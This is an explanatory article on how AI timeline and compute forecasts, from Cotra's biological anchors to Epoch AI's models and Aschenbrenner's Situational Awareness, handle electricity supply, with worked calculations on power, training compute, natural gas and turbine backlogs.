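# How AI timeline and compute forecasts treat electricity supply

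## How electricity, chips and training compute are connected

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The usual level is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Most well-known forecasts depend on a forecast of computing power, because AI models have improved fairly steadily as developers used more computation to train them. A model learns from data during training and later answers users during inference. Both stages run on specialized chips in data centers, and the chips need electricity. Anyone who predicts a certain amount of computation by a certain year therefore also predicts, knowingly or not, that there will be enough electricity for it.

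For a long time, AI training needed too little electricity to worry about. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its record-breaking March 2023 model, on a cluster of chips that drew about 22 megawatts (MW). Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at a site in Memphis with a peak of around 150 MW. These figures come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The largest single sites now draw about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW.

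### Units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). People also use "compute" to mean a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two meanings are often confused.

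Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts by 8-bit speed. By this measure, a GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

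An H100-equivalent measures only processing speed. According to the same Epoch AI figures, an H100 in a working data center needs about 1,450 watts for itself and the computing equipment around it. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Converting a forecast from H100-equivalents to gigawatts therefore requires an assumption about which generation of chip will be used.

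An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but running one in a data center takes about 1,700 watts, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. The rest of the server and the network nearly double the chip's own wattage, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth. Power is therefore reported in two ways. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while facility power covers the whole site and is 20–50% higher by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies often quote gigawatts without saying which they mean.

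### Installed capacity and average output

Power capacity is the most electricity that a plant or grid can supply, or a site can draw, at one moment. Generation is what power plants produce over a period, in terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing a year's generation by the 8,760 hours in the year gives average output, which is expressed in gigawatts like capacity but is a different quantity.

In 2023 the United States had about 1,200 GW of installed capacity and generated 4,178 TWh, which Epoch AI converts to an average of 477 GW, or 40% of capacity. The ratio was almost the same in 2025, for which *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, from the government's energy statistics agency (EIA), gives 1,281 GW and 4,429 TWh, an average of 506 GW. Average output is well below capacity because wind and sunshine vary, demand changes through the day, and some gas plants run only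 for a few hours on the hottest afternoons. New capacity therefore overstates new supply. Capacity grew by about 50 GW from 2024 to 2025 while average output grew by about 14 GW, based on the 2025 figures and EIA's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025).

AI's share of US power can look more than twice as large when compared with average output instead of installed capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gave 30 GW as the upper end of its forecast for AI data centers in the United States by late 2027. That is 2.3% of installed capacity in 2025 and 5.9% of average output. The two measures are also easily confused. A footnote in the same piece gives the country's "total power capacity" as around 500 GW, which is actually its average output.

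Neither percentage is a like-for-like comparison, because data centers do not run at full capacity all year. Epoch AI estimates that their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity. At 70%, the 30 GW would consume 184 TWh a year, or about 4% of American generation, which is the fair figure for energy use.

Whether the grid has room for more data centers depends on the few hours a year when demand peaks, so the 700-odd GW gap between average output and installed capacity does not measure how much power they can draw. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could have 76 GW of spare capacity for data centers if they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption by partly shutting down at those times. Developers have not yet solved the technical problems of doing this at scale.

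### From a gigawatt to a training run

One identity connects the electricity to the computation:

*training compute = power × energy efficiency × hardware utilization × duration*

Training compute is the product of power, energy efficiency, utilization and duration. Power is measured in watts, or joules per second, and duration in seconds. Energy efficiency is the number of operations the hardware can perform per joule at its top speed, including overhead. Utilization is the share of that top speed that a real training run achieves, which EPRI says is typically 30–40%. When the four are multiplied, the joules and seconds cancel, leaving FLOP.

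The formula works for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days with about 27 MW of power. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI reports.

Now take a site with 1 GW of facility power, full of H100s, that trains one model for 100 days:

1. At 1,700 watts per chip, 1 GW runs about 590,000 H100s.
2. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, their combined top speed is 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
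3. At 40% utilization, the working speed is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
4. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is a hundred times the training compute of GPT-4 and five times that of Grok 3. The run would use 2.4 TWh, only about 0.05% of what the United States generates in a year. The difficulty is supplying a gigawatt to one place for months.

The amount of training compute a gigawatt can support depends heavily on the chips. With GB200s instead of H100s, and a fifth added for cooling and distribution, the same gigawatt yields about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would in theory double that again, to 7 × 10²⁷, although EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice. A forecast that specifies only "a 1 GW training run" therefore leaves the amount of compute uncertain by a factor of three or four.

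### Growth rates multiply

Training compute is the product of power, energy efficiency, duration and utilization. If utilization stays constant, the yearly growth factor of compute is therefore the product of the growth factors of the other three. EPRI uses this relationship to infer how fast power has grown. Training compute has grown about 4× a year, the length of training runs 1.26×, and the energy efficiency of leading chips about 1.4×, so power must have grown 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27× a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for about three fifths of the growth in compute, better chips for a quarter, and longer runs for the rest.

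Training runs will soon stop getting longer, which will remove one source of compute growth. EPRI cites an estimate by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later, with newer chips and methods, would overtake it. Once runs stop getting longer, power has to grow 2.86× a year to keep compute growing at 4× a year. If power keeps growing at 2.27× a year, compute growth slows to about 3.2× a year.

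The identity holds by definition, so it does not show how the other factors will respond when one changes. EPRI warns that the factors depend on one another. More efficient chips might reduce the demand for power, or developers short of power might use them to train larger models on the same supply. If training runs lengthen more slowly, companies might build bigger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. Much of the disagreement between the forecasts is about choices like these.

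### One run, one company, the world

Forecasts quote power at widely different scales. EPRI estimates that the largest single training runs drew 100–150 MW in 2025. The largest single site, xAI's Colossus 2, had reached about 950 MW of IT power by June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's whole fleet, spread over many sites, stood at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of roughly 30 GW at that time, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the largest training runs of 2025 each drew about half a percent of the world's AI power capacity.

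Power figures for a company and for the world are comparable only if they treat overhead the same way. OpenAI's share of the world total is roughly 8–10% if its 1.9 GW figure counts only IT power, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely. Dividing 1.9 GW directly by the world total gives 6%, because the world total covers whole facilities, including overhead.

A company also doesn't use all its chips to train one model. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Ostrovsky describes three developers, including OpenAI, that each spent less than a quarter of their research and development compute on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. A forecast of 10 GW for the leading company is therefore a much weaker claim about training than a forecast of a 10 GW training run.

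### Why a compute forecast is not yet a timeline

Developers also make software progress, finding better algorithms and training methods that give the same capability for less compute. EPRI cites an estimate that this has cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from software since some base year. With training compute growing 4× a year and software gains of 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. After two years it is up 144-fold, the product of 16× from hardware and longer runs and 9× from software. A power shortage directly affects only training compute. It may also slow software progress indirectly, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute.

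To get from a forecast of effective compute to a date for advanced AI, a forecaster must also estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires. The evidence for such estimates is far thinner than the evidence about chips and power plants, so two people can agree on every gigawatt through 2035 and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. The same power shortfall, meaning the gap between the power the forecasted compute would need and the power available, can therefore shift one forecaster's date a great deal and another's hardly at all.

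### Four treatments of power

The main forecasts differ in where power enters the calculation, if it enters at all.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report projects compute from spending and chip prices, without treating electricity as a limit. That omission was easier to defend then than it is now, since extrapolating EPRI's growth rate backwards suggests that the largest training runs of 2020 drew roughly 2 MW.

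In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the electricity requirement as an obstacle but argues that the United States could meet it.

Epoch AI's analysis of scaling to 2030 treats power as a supply limit. It starts from the electricity that developers could plausibly obtain and uses the identity to calculate the largest training run that this electricity would support.

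In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on computing power to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) calculates power demand from chip production, whereas Epoch AI uses power supply as an input. Dean multiplies the number of chips the industry is projected to make by the watts each will need, then compares the total with installed capacity. Adding a power shortage to Epoch AI's inputs would directly lower its estimate of compute, but Dean's projection would change only if someone compared the calculated demand with what the grid can deliver and then reduced the number of chips.

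## Brain-anchored models, which forecast compute from money and chip prices

Ajeya Cotra published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she treated compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. She therefore forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when somebody would be able and willing to pay for a training run large enough to produce it.

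### How much compute the brain comparison implies

Cotra first estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁵, about what one H100 can do. Machines that people design tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, but a transformative model would not need every skill that evolution gave humans. Given both points, she guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times the median, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to run.

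Training takes far more compute. A model of that size would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and models with more parameters need more examples to learn from. Cotra estimated from published experiments on language models that the number of examples needed grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, which implies roughly 10¹³ examples. If the model spends one second on each example at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes 10¹³ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Her full probability distributions center on a figure about ten times higher.

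The effective horizon is Cotra's term for the time it takes to tell whether a model has done a task well, and required compute rises in proportion to it. One second is enough when a model is learning to predict the next word of a text, but when it is learning to plan a research project, months may pass before anyone can tell whether the plan was good. Cotra considered short horizons of up to 1,000 seconds, medium ones of up to a million seconds (about 12 days) and long ones of up to a billion (about 32 years).

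She also included three other anchors. One equates training compute with the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, around 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments. Another uses the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last gives the model only as many parameters as would fit in the human genome. Her weights were 20% for short horizons, 30% for medium, 15% for long, 10% each for the genome and evolution, and 5% for the lifetime. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

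Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which builds on Cotra's work, gives the combined median requirement as 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed that software progress would halve this requirement every two to three years, until the total reduction reached a limit of between one and five orders of magnitude.

### How much compute a developer could afford

The other half of the model is a multiplication:

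*affordable compute = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar*

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP of computation in 2020. She assumed this amount would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 and leveling off near 10²⁴ late in the century. She also assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years (Davidson's report gives 2.5 years).

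Spending can't double forever, so Cotra set a ceiling based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. She concluded that a government might put 1% of GDP a year into a project of this kind for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost 1% of one year's GDP. With American GDP starting at about $21 trillion in 2020 and growing 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion. After that it grows only as fast as the economy.

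The multiplication gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, growing by 1.87× a year. Grok 3's training compute was almost exactly that, so this half of the model did very well over its first five years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also says Cotra came close on both spending and prices. Her large error was in software progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year but has been about 200%.

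In the model, the chance that enough compute would be affordable was about 46% by 2050 and passed 50% in 2052. Cotra thought the reasons transformative AI might come earlier or later than this roughly canceled out, and gave 2050 as her median. She considered any median between 2040 and 2080 plausible.

These dates depend heavily on the money and price inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, and Hadshar and the institute later fed the answers into Cotra's model. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and compute prices to halve only every 4.1 years. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Some of those forecasts had proved wrong by 2023.

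In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she explained that AI that automated most AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training it might need only short horizons. She also found that she had set the 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar almost ten times too low, partly because large companies pay much less for compute than the public rental price she had used. None of her reasons for the revision involved electricity.

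The original model includes electricity only as part of the price of computation. Cotra based FLOP per dollar on the cost of renting an Nvidia V100, an older AI chip, for about $1 an hour, which has to cover the cloud company's power bill. More expensive electricity would therefore make computation slightly more expensive, but a developer in the model who can afford a training run can always get the power for it.

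### Three successors

Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the requirement but raised the median to 10³⁶ FLOP, because he was forecasting AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than transformative AI. His main addition was a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the design of chips and algorithms, leading to better AI that can do more of those tasks.

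Davidson also changed the assumption about what limits compute. He expected governments and companies to "wake up" to AI's economic value at some point, after which the world's supply of compute would depend on how fast factories could produce chips rather than on how much anyone would pay. To estimate that speed, he looked at the chipmaker TSMC's revenue growth, munitions production in the Second World War and how long a chip factory takes to build. He settled on growth of about 25% a year in the number of chips, with total spending on compute eventually leveling off at 10% of world output.

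This is a physical limit, as a power shortage would be, but Davidson applied it only to chips, and his model has no variable for electricity. Slow chip production does hold down AI's total demand for power. It limits a single training run much less, because Davidson let the share of the world's compute in the largest run roughly double each year, up to a maximum such as 30% of all compute for four months. Concentrating existing chips in this way needs no new power plants in total, but it does need an enormous amount of power at one site, or at several sites with very fast links between them.

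With Davidson's own settings, the model forecast full automation of cognitive work in about 2040, although Astral Codex Ten gives the median as 2043. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* later reran the model with newer data, in which effective compute grows about 12× a year instead of 2.5×, and got a mean of 2030.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) uses measured scaling laws, which relate a language model's accuracy to its size and training data, instead of comparisons with the brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need before human judges struggled to tell its work from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. This gives an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating it, so Epoch AI shifted the estimates downward.

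The affordability half is still Cotra's. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when

*software gains × spending × FLOP per dollar > required compute*

Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and rises toward a ceiling that Epoch AI put between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. The median date is 2029, with a 10% chance of 2084 or later.

Electricity is missing even as a cost. Epoch AI calculated FLOP per dollar by dividing the operations that a top chip performs over its working life by a purchase price of $5,000, without including the cost of running the chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that estimates of computation per dollar often make this simplification, counting the hardware but not the energy.

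Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, embeds the same kind of compute forecast in a model of the whole economy. Cotra and the Direct Approach extrapolate spending from a trend, whereas investment in GATE depends on the returns from automation, so spending on compute can rise very quickly once AI starts doing valuable work. With median parameters, GATE reaches full automation in 2034. Its three main parts are a compute-based model of AI development, a model of task automation, and a model of economic growth in which rapid changes in investment are costly. Electricity supply is not one of them, though those costs partly stand in for it.

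### The case for leaving electricity out

Electricity is a small part of a training run's cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* separates the cost of the hardware from the cost of the energy to run it. Cotra's 2025 run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 0.2 GW for 100 days on H100s, or 480 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $38 million of the $1 billion budget. If the price of electricity tripled, the run would cost about 8% more. Affordable compute grows by 1.87× a year, which would offset the increase in about six weeks.

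Cotra was also forecasting 30 years ahead. Her spending ceiling implies a training run that draws about 80 GW in the early 2040s, if computation per joule improves as fast as computation per dollar. That is a sixth of the average electricity output of the United States in 2025, and a country could build that much capacity with two decades' notice. A power shortage that cut compute by a factor of three or four would also be small compared with her other uncertainties, since her anchors for required compute span 17 orders of magnitude.

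This is a good defense of the 2020 report, but it is much weaker for the models that followed, because their dates are much closer. The median of the Direct Approach was only six years away when Epoch AI published it, and new power plants and grid connections can take years no matter how much a developer pays. A developer who has paid for chips but has no electricity for them can't do any training, even if electricity was only 4% of the budget. Because electricity is such a small share of the cost, developers will outbid almost anyone for it, but there may still not be enough for sale in the right place.

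Electricity is not always a small share of the cost, either. Its share rises when computation per dollar grows faster than computation per joule. Cotra's 2022 correction implies that $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. On H100s, the electricity for that run would cost around $380 million, more than a third of the budget.

GATE's adjustment costs partly address the objection. The faster investment in compute grows, the less compute each extra dollar adds. This slows the buildout realistically without anyone having to specify which input is scarce. But in such a model, more money always buys at least some more compute right away, whereas a real site waiting for its grid connection gets no power from the grid until the connection is finished. Adjustment costs also treat all shortages alike, so they can't show whether a shortage of power would hold back AI while chips were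 plentiful.

### Adding a power limit

A more direct repair is to calculate affordable compute twice and keep the lower result:

*affordable compute = the smaller of*
*(a) spending × FLOP per dollar*
*(b) available power × energy efficiency × utilization × duration*

Line (a) is Cotra's formula, and line (b) is the identity that connects electricity to a training run. The rest of a brain-anchored model can stay the same. Software progress still lowers the compute requirement each year, and the forecast date is still the year when affordable compute meets that requirement.

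An example needs three sets of assumptions:

- **Money.** Spending and FLOP per dollar follow Cotra's original figures.
- **Chips.** In 2025, 1 GW of H100s yields 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. Energy efficiency then doubles every 2.5 years, the rate that AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* gives for computers in general around 2015.
- **Power.** A developer can put at most 1 GW into a single run in 2026, and this maximum grows by 20% a year.

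Energy efficiency and FLOP per dollar improve at the same rate here, so a dollar of training always needs the same amount of power. Spending doubles every two years, and the power it requires therefore does too, rising from 0.2 GW in 2025 to 1.1 GW in 2030. Since 2.1 GW is available in 2030, money is still the limit. The power required matches the power available in late 2033, at about 4 GW, and from then on power is the limit. By 2040 the budget would pay for 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which needs 36 GW. Only 13 GW is available, so the largest possible run is 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about a third of what the developer could afford.

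The crossover date moves a great deal when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption changed | When power becomes the limit |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2033 |
| Energy efficiency grows 1.4× a year, EPRI's figure for leading AI chips | Late 2038 |
| Spending doubles every year | Late 2027 |
| Available power grows 50% a year | Never |

Power eventually becomes the limit if the compute that money can buy keeps growing faster than available power and energy efficiency combined. The power drawn by the largest training runs and the capacity of the largest single site have both recently grown about 2.3× a year, far faster than the rates in the example. Supply has kept up so far, but the forecasts that treat power explicitly disagree about how long that can continue.

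In the example, the shortage is widest in about 2042, when the budget would require roughly four times the available power. Spending then reaches its ceiling and its growth slows to 3% a year, while power keeps growing at 20%. Power catches up in the early 2050s, and money becomes the limit again. Cotra's assumption that money can buy enough electricity therefore fails for about 18 years in the middle of her forecast and holds the rest of the time. GATE's 2034 and the date of about 2040 from Davidson's original settings fall within those 18 years. The Direct Approach's 2029 and the 2030 from the rerun of Davidson's model come before power becomes the limit.

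## Situational Awareness and the claim that the power problem can be solved

When Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, training a leading model took a few tens of megawatts. He forecast that by about 2030 the largest training cluster would draw 100 GW. Unlike Cotra, he treated electricity as the hardest input to obtain, but he thought the United States could supply it. He also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, meaning AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Reaching AGI by that date would require far less than 100 GW.

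### The trillion-dollar cluster

The power forecast is in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner started from GPT-4's cluster in 2022, which he counted as 10,000 H100-equivalents. He then extrapolated the past growth of training compute, half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, to the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

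| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost of that cluster | Its power | Yearly investment in all AI | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
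| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

The last two columns come from a separate estimate, which covers all the world's AI chips and in which total investment doubles every year. It uses American electricity generation only for scale, since Aschenbrenner didn't expect all of the chips to be in the United States. His 20% for 2028 is an average of about 97 GW, ten times the power of that year's largest cluster. By 2030, AI worldwide would use as much electricity as the United States generates, and a single cluster would use a fifth of that amount.

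Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout. The research firm SemiAnalysis put an H100 at about 1.4 kW with cooling and networking, and he rounded down because he expected modest efficiency gains from later chips. His assumption was accurate for 2026, since a GB200 needs almost exactly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, including cooling and power distribution.

The assumption looks worse for later years. If the energy efficiency of leading chips keeps improving at EPRI's rate of 1.4× a year, 10 million H100-equivalents will need only about 5 GW in 2028, and 100 million will need about 26 GW in 2030. Aschenbrenner thought that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, developers would use the same amount of power and get more compute from it. The gigawatts in his table are therefore best read as a forecast of how much power developers will want, whatever chips they have.

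### The natural gas argument

Aschenbrenner calls power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply, ahead of chips. A developer might wait a year for chips, but power, land, permits and construction take longer. The grid had little spare capacity, long contracts tied up most existing power, and a new gigawatt-scale nuclear plant takes a decade to build. American generation had grown barely 5% in ten years, and utilities expected it to grow another 4.7% over the next five. A single 100 GW cluster would need about 20% of American generation.

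His solution was natural gas. A 10 GW cluster, he wrote, would take only a few percent of American gas production. For 100 GW he gave these steps:

1. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Simple generators could turn that into almost 150 GW of continuous power. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, could get 250 GW from it.
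2. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells.
3. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could do the job in less than a year. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs at the time, and about 80 in 2019.
4. Gas plants cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW would cost about $100 billion.
5. A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, and simple generators take less.

Aschenbrenner's count of 1,200 wells is too low by his own figures. He assumed a new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so 1,200 wells would produce 12 billion. At his conversion rates, generating 100 GW takes 14.4 billion cubic feet a day in combined-cycle plants (1,440 wells) or 24 billion in simple generators (2,400 wells). He also wrote that two new wells a month would replace the gas the cluster used. At 20 billion cubic feet per well, that is about right for a 10 GW cluster, but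 a 100 GW cluster would need more than 20 new wells a month.

The argument holds despite these errors. Forty rigs could drill 2,400 wells in 20 months, and about seven rigs could then keep up production for the combined-cycle plants, so gas production would not prevent a 100 GW cluster.

A more serious gap is that the steps cover only one cluster. Aschenbrenner also estimates that all AI will use an average of about 485 GW in 2030. He calculated that if American shale gas production doubled again, as it did in the previous decade, all the extra gas could power almost four 100 GW clusters. That would still be less than 485 GW, although other countries would supply part of the total.

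### Turbines

Aschenbrenner expected the turbines to be harder to get than the gas, but still thought they were "doable". Mark Nelson of the consultancy Radiant Energy Group told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient ones. One is GE Vernova, whose order book shows how far demand exceeds production.

GE Vernova had 62 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 116 GW by the end of June 2026, according to its results for the second quarter of 2026. The company expected to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, rising to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, it will make about 113 GW from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, slightly less than customers had already ordered or reserved.

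In late 2025, GE Vernova's delivery queue ran into 2029, as Energy Central (2025) noted in *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. By July 2026, the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. A plant can't start up before its turbine arrives, so if a buyer with no place in the queue began Aschenbrenner's two-year build in mid-2026, it would finish in 2031 at the earliest instead of 2028.

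If AI spending fell, some buyers would presumably give up their places in the queue. The 116 GW includes reservations as well as firm orders, and customers converted only 10 GW to firm orders in the second quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). But the queue was still growing in the autumn. In its report on the third quarter, ServerNews (2026) gave a new forecast of at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

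Prices have also risen, but this weakens the argument much less. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews. If the cost of a whole plant rose by half, Aschenbrenner's $100 billion would become $150 billion, for a cluster that costs more than $1 trillion.

Turbine supply is the weak point in the argument that a 100 GW cluster could be powered in 2030. The cluster would need nearly all the turbines GE Vernova can make between mid-2026 and the end of the decade, and other customers have already claimed them. A 10 GW cluster would need only half a year's output at the current rate, which a developer could have secured by ordering early enough. Developers have placed large orders of this kind. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his forecasts against events, describes ten gas plants that Meta ordered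 for Hyperion, a planned 7.5 GW data center in Louisiana.

### Whether buyers can pay for more turbines

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean (2025) argue that turbines are scarce because of too little investment in turbine factories, which AI companies have plenty of money to fund. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, and Romeo Dean also wrote the *AI 2027* compute forecast.

Turbine makers have good reasons to be cautious about expanding. In the early 2000s they added capacity to meet a forecast boom in electricity demand, but demand collapsed and the overcapacity nearly bankrupted them. A new factory takes decades to pay for itself, so building one makes sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

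Patel and Dean reply that AI companies could make the investment worthwhile within a few years. They estimate that the three largest turbine makers expect to earn $100 billion from about 100 GW of turbines over five years, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If buyers paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, so paying double for it would be worthwhile if the electricity arrived sooner. Each month of delay idles chips that make up most of the cost and lose their value in about three years.

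The events of 2026 are a partial test of this, and so far they favor the cautious view for the next few years. Prices rose by almost half, yet GE Vernova's target for 2028 was 24 GW a year in both late 2025 and July 2026. The July plan does include 30 GW for 2030, so output is responding, but slowly. The company doesn't seem short of cash, since it held $13.1 billion at the end of June and paid out more to shareholders in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That suggests expansion is limited by the time it takes and the fear of another bust, which higher prices alone don't remove. Long contracts that buyers can't cancel might do more than higher prices.

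Other manufacturers may add supply. ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is upgrading its turbine production and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American gas turbine orders.

A rich buyer can also get turbines without any new factories, by outbidding a poorer buyer for a place in the queue. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes the price rise to AI, but data center operators make up only a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. That leaves plenty of other buyers to outbid, although some are probably utilities that want the turbines to supply data centers. Outbidding them could be enough for one developer that wants 10 GW, but it would help AI as a whole much less. Aschenbrenner's table has AI's share of American electricity rising from 5% to 20% between 2026 and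 2028, an increase of about 73 GW in average power, while GE Vernova's entire output for 2027 and 2028 will be about 46 GW.

Developers can also avoid large turbines. GE Vernova's customers ordered 61 aeroderivative turbines, smaller machines based on jet engines, in the second quarter of 2026. Solar panels with batteries are another option, which Aschenbrenner considered possible but harder than gas. Patel and Dean estimate that a 1 GW data center running only on solar would need 4–7 GW of panels on 20,000 acres, and 30,000 workers to install the panels. Austin Vernon, who helped Aschenbrenner with his gas estimates, told them that panels fixed in place might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers.

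Aschenbrenner's steps leave out the workers needed to build the data centers under any of these options. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 people. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and Patel and Dean think high pay could attract enough of them for the next few years.

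### What Aschenbrenner predicts and what he urges

Aschenbrenner wrote that the power constraint "can, must, and will be solved." "Can" is an engineering claim, "must" is a recommendation and "will" is a forecast, and the evidence for each is different.

Situational Awareness forecasts that somebody will build the clusters, but leaves open whether they will be built in the United States or in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which could then steal the AI systems or seize the data centers. To avoid that risk, it recommends that companies and the government drop climate commitments that stand in the way of gas. Failing that, it recommends broad deregulation so that developers can quickly build huge solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects. It proposes exemptions from federal environmental review, faster permits for transmission lines, federal power to override utility regulation,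 and using federal authority to free up land.

Companies have turned to gas on a large scale, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Besides Meta's plants, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists a 5 GW project in West Texas by Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1, and more than 250 GW of planned gas capacity across the country. That is over 12 years of GE Vernova's current worldwide turbine output, so many of these plants won't open soon. The Gulf buildout he warned against is also going ahead. A campus in the United Arab Emirates is due to reach 5 GW eventually, and the US government has approved exports of advanced chips to the region.

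He also called the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made", which is truer of some delays than others. Connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid takes more than five years, according to Patel and Dean, and changes to the rules might shorten that. This delay is one reason developers put gas plants next to their data centers. But there is also a queue for gas turbines, because the few manufacturers that make them have limited capacity. Deregulation would shorten that queue only indirectly, by making it easier to build other sources of power.

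### The 2027 date and the 10 GW cluster

Aschenbrenner made his case for AGI by 2027 in another chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he measured progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. He estimated that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 added 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude and took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

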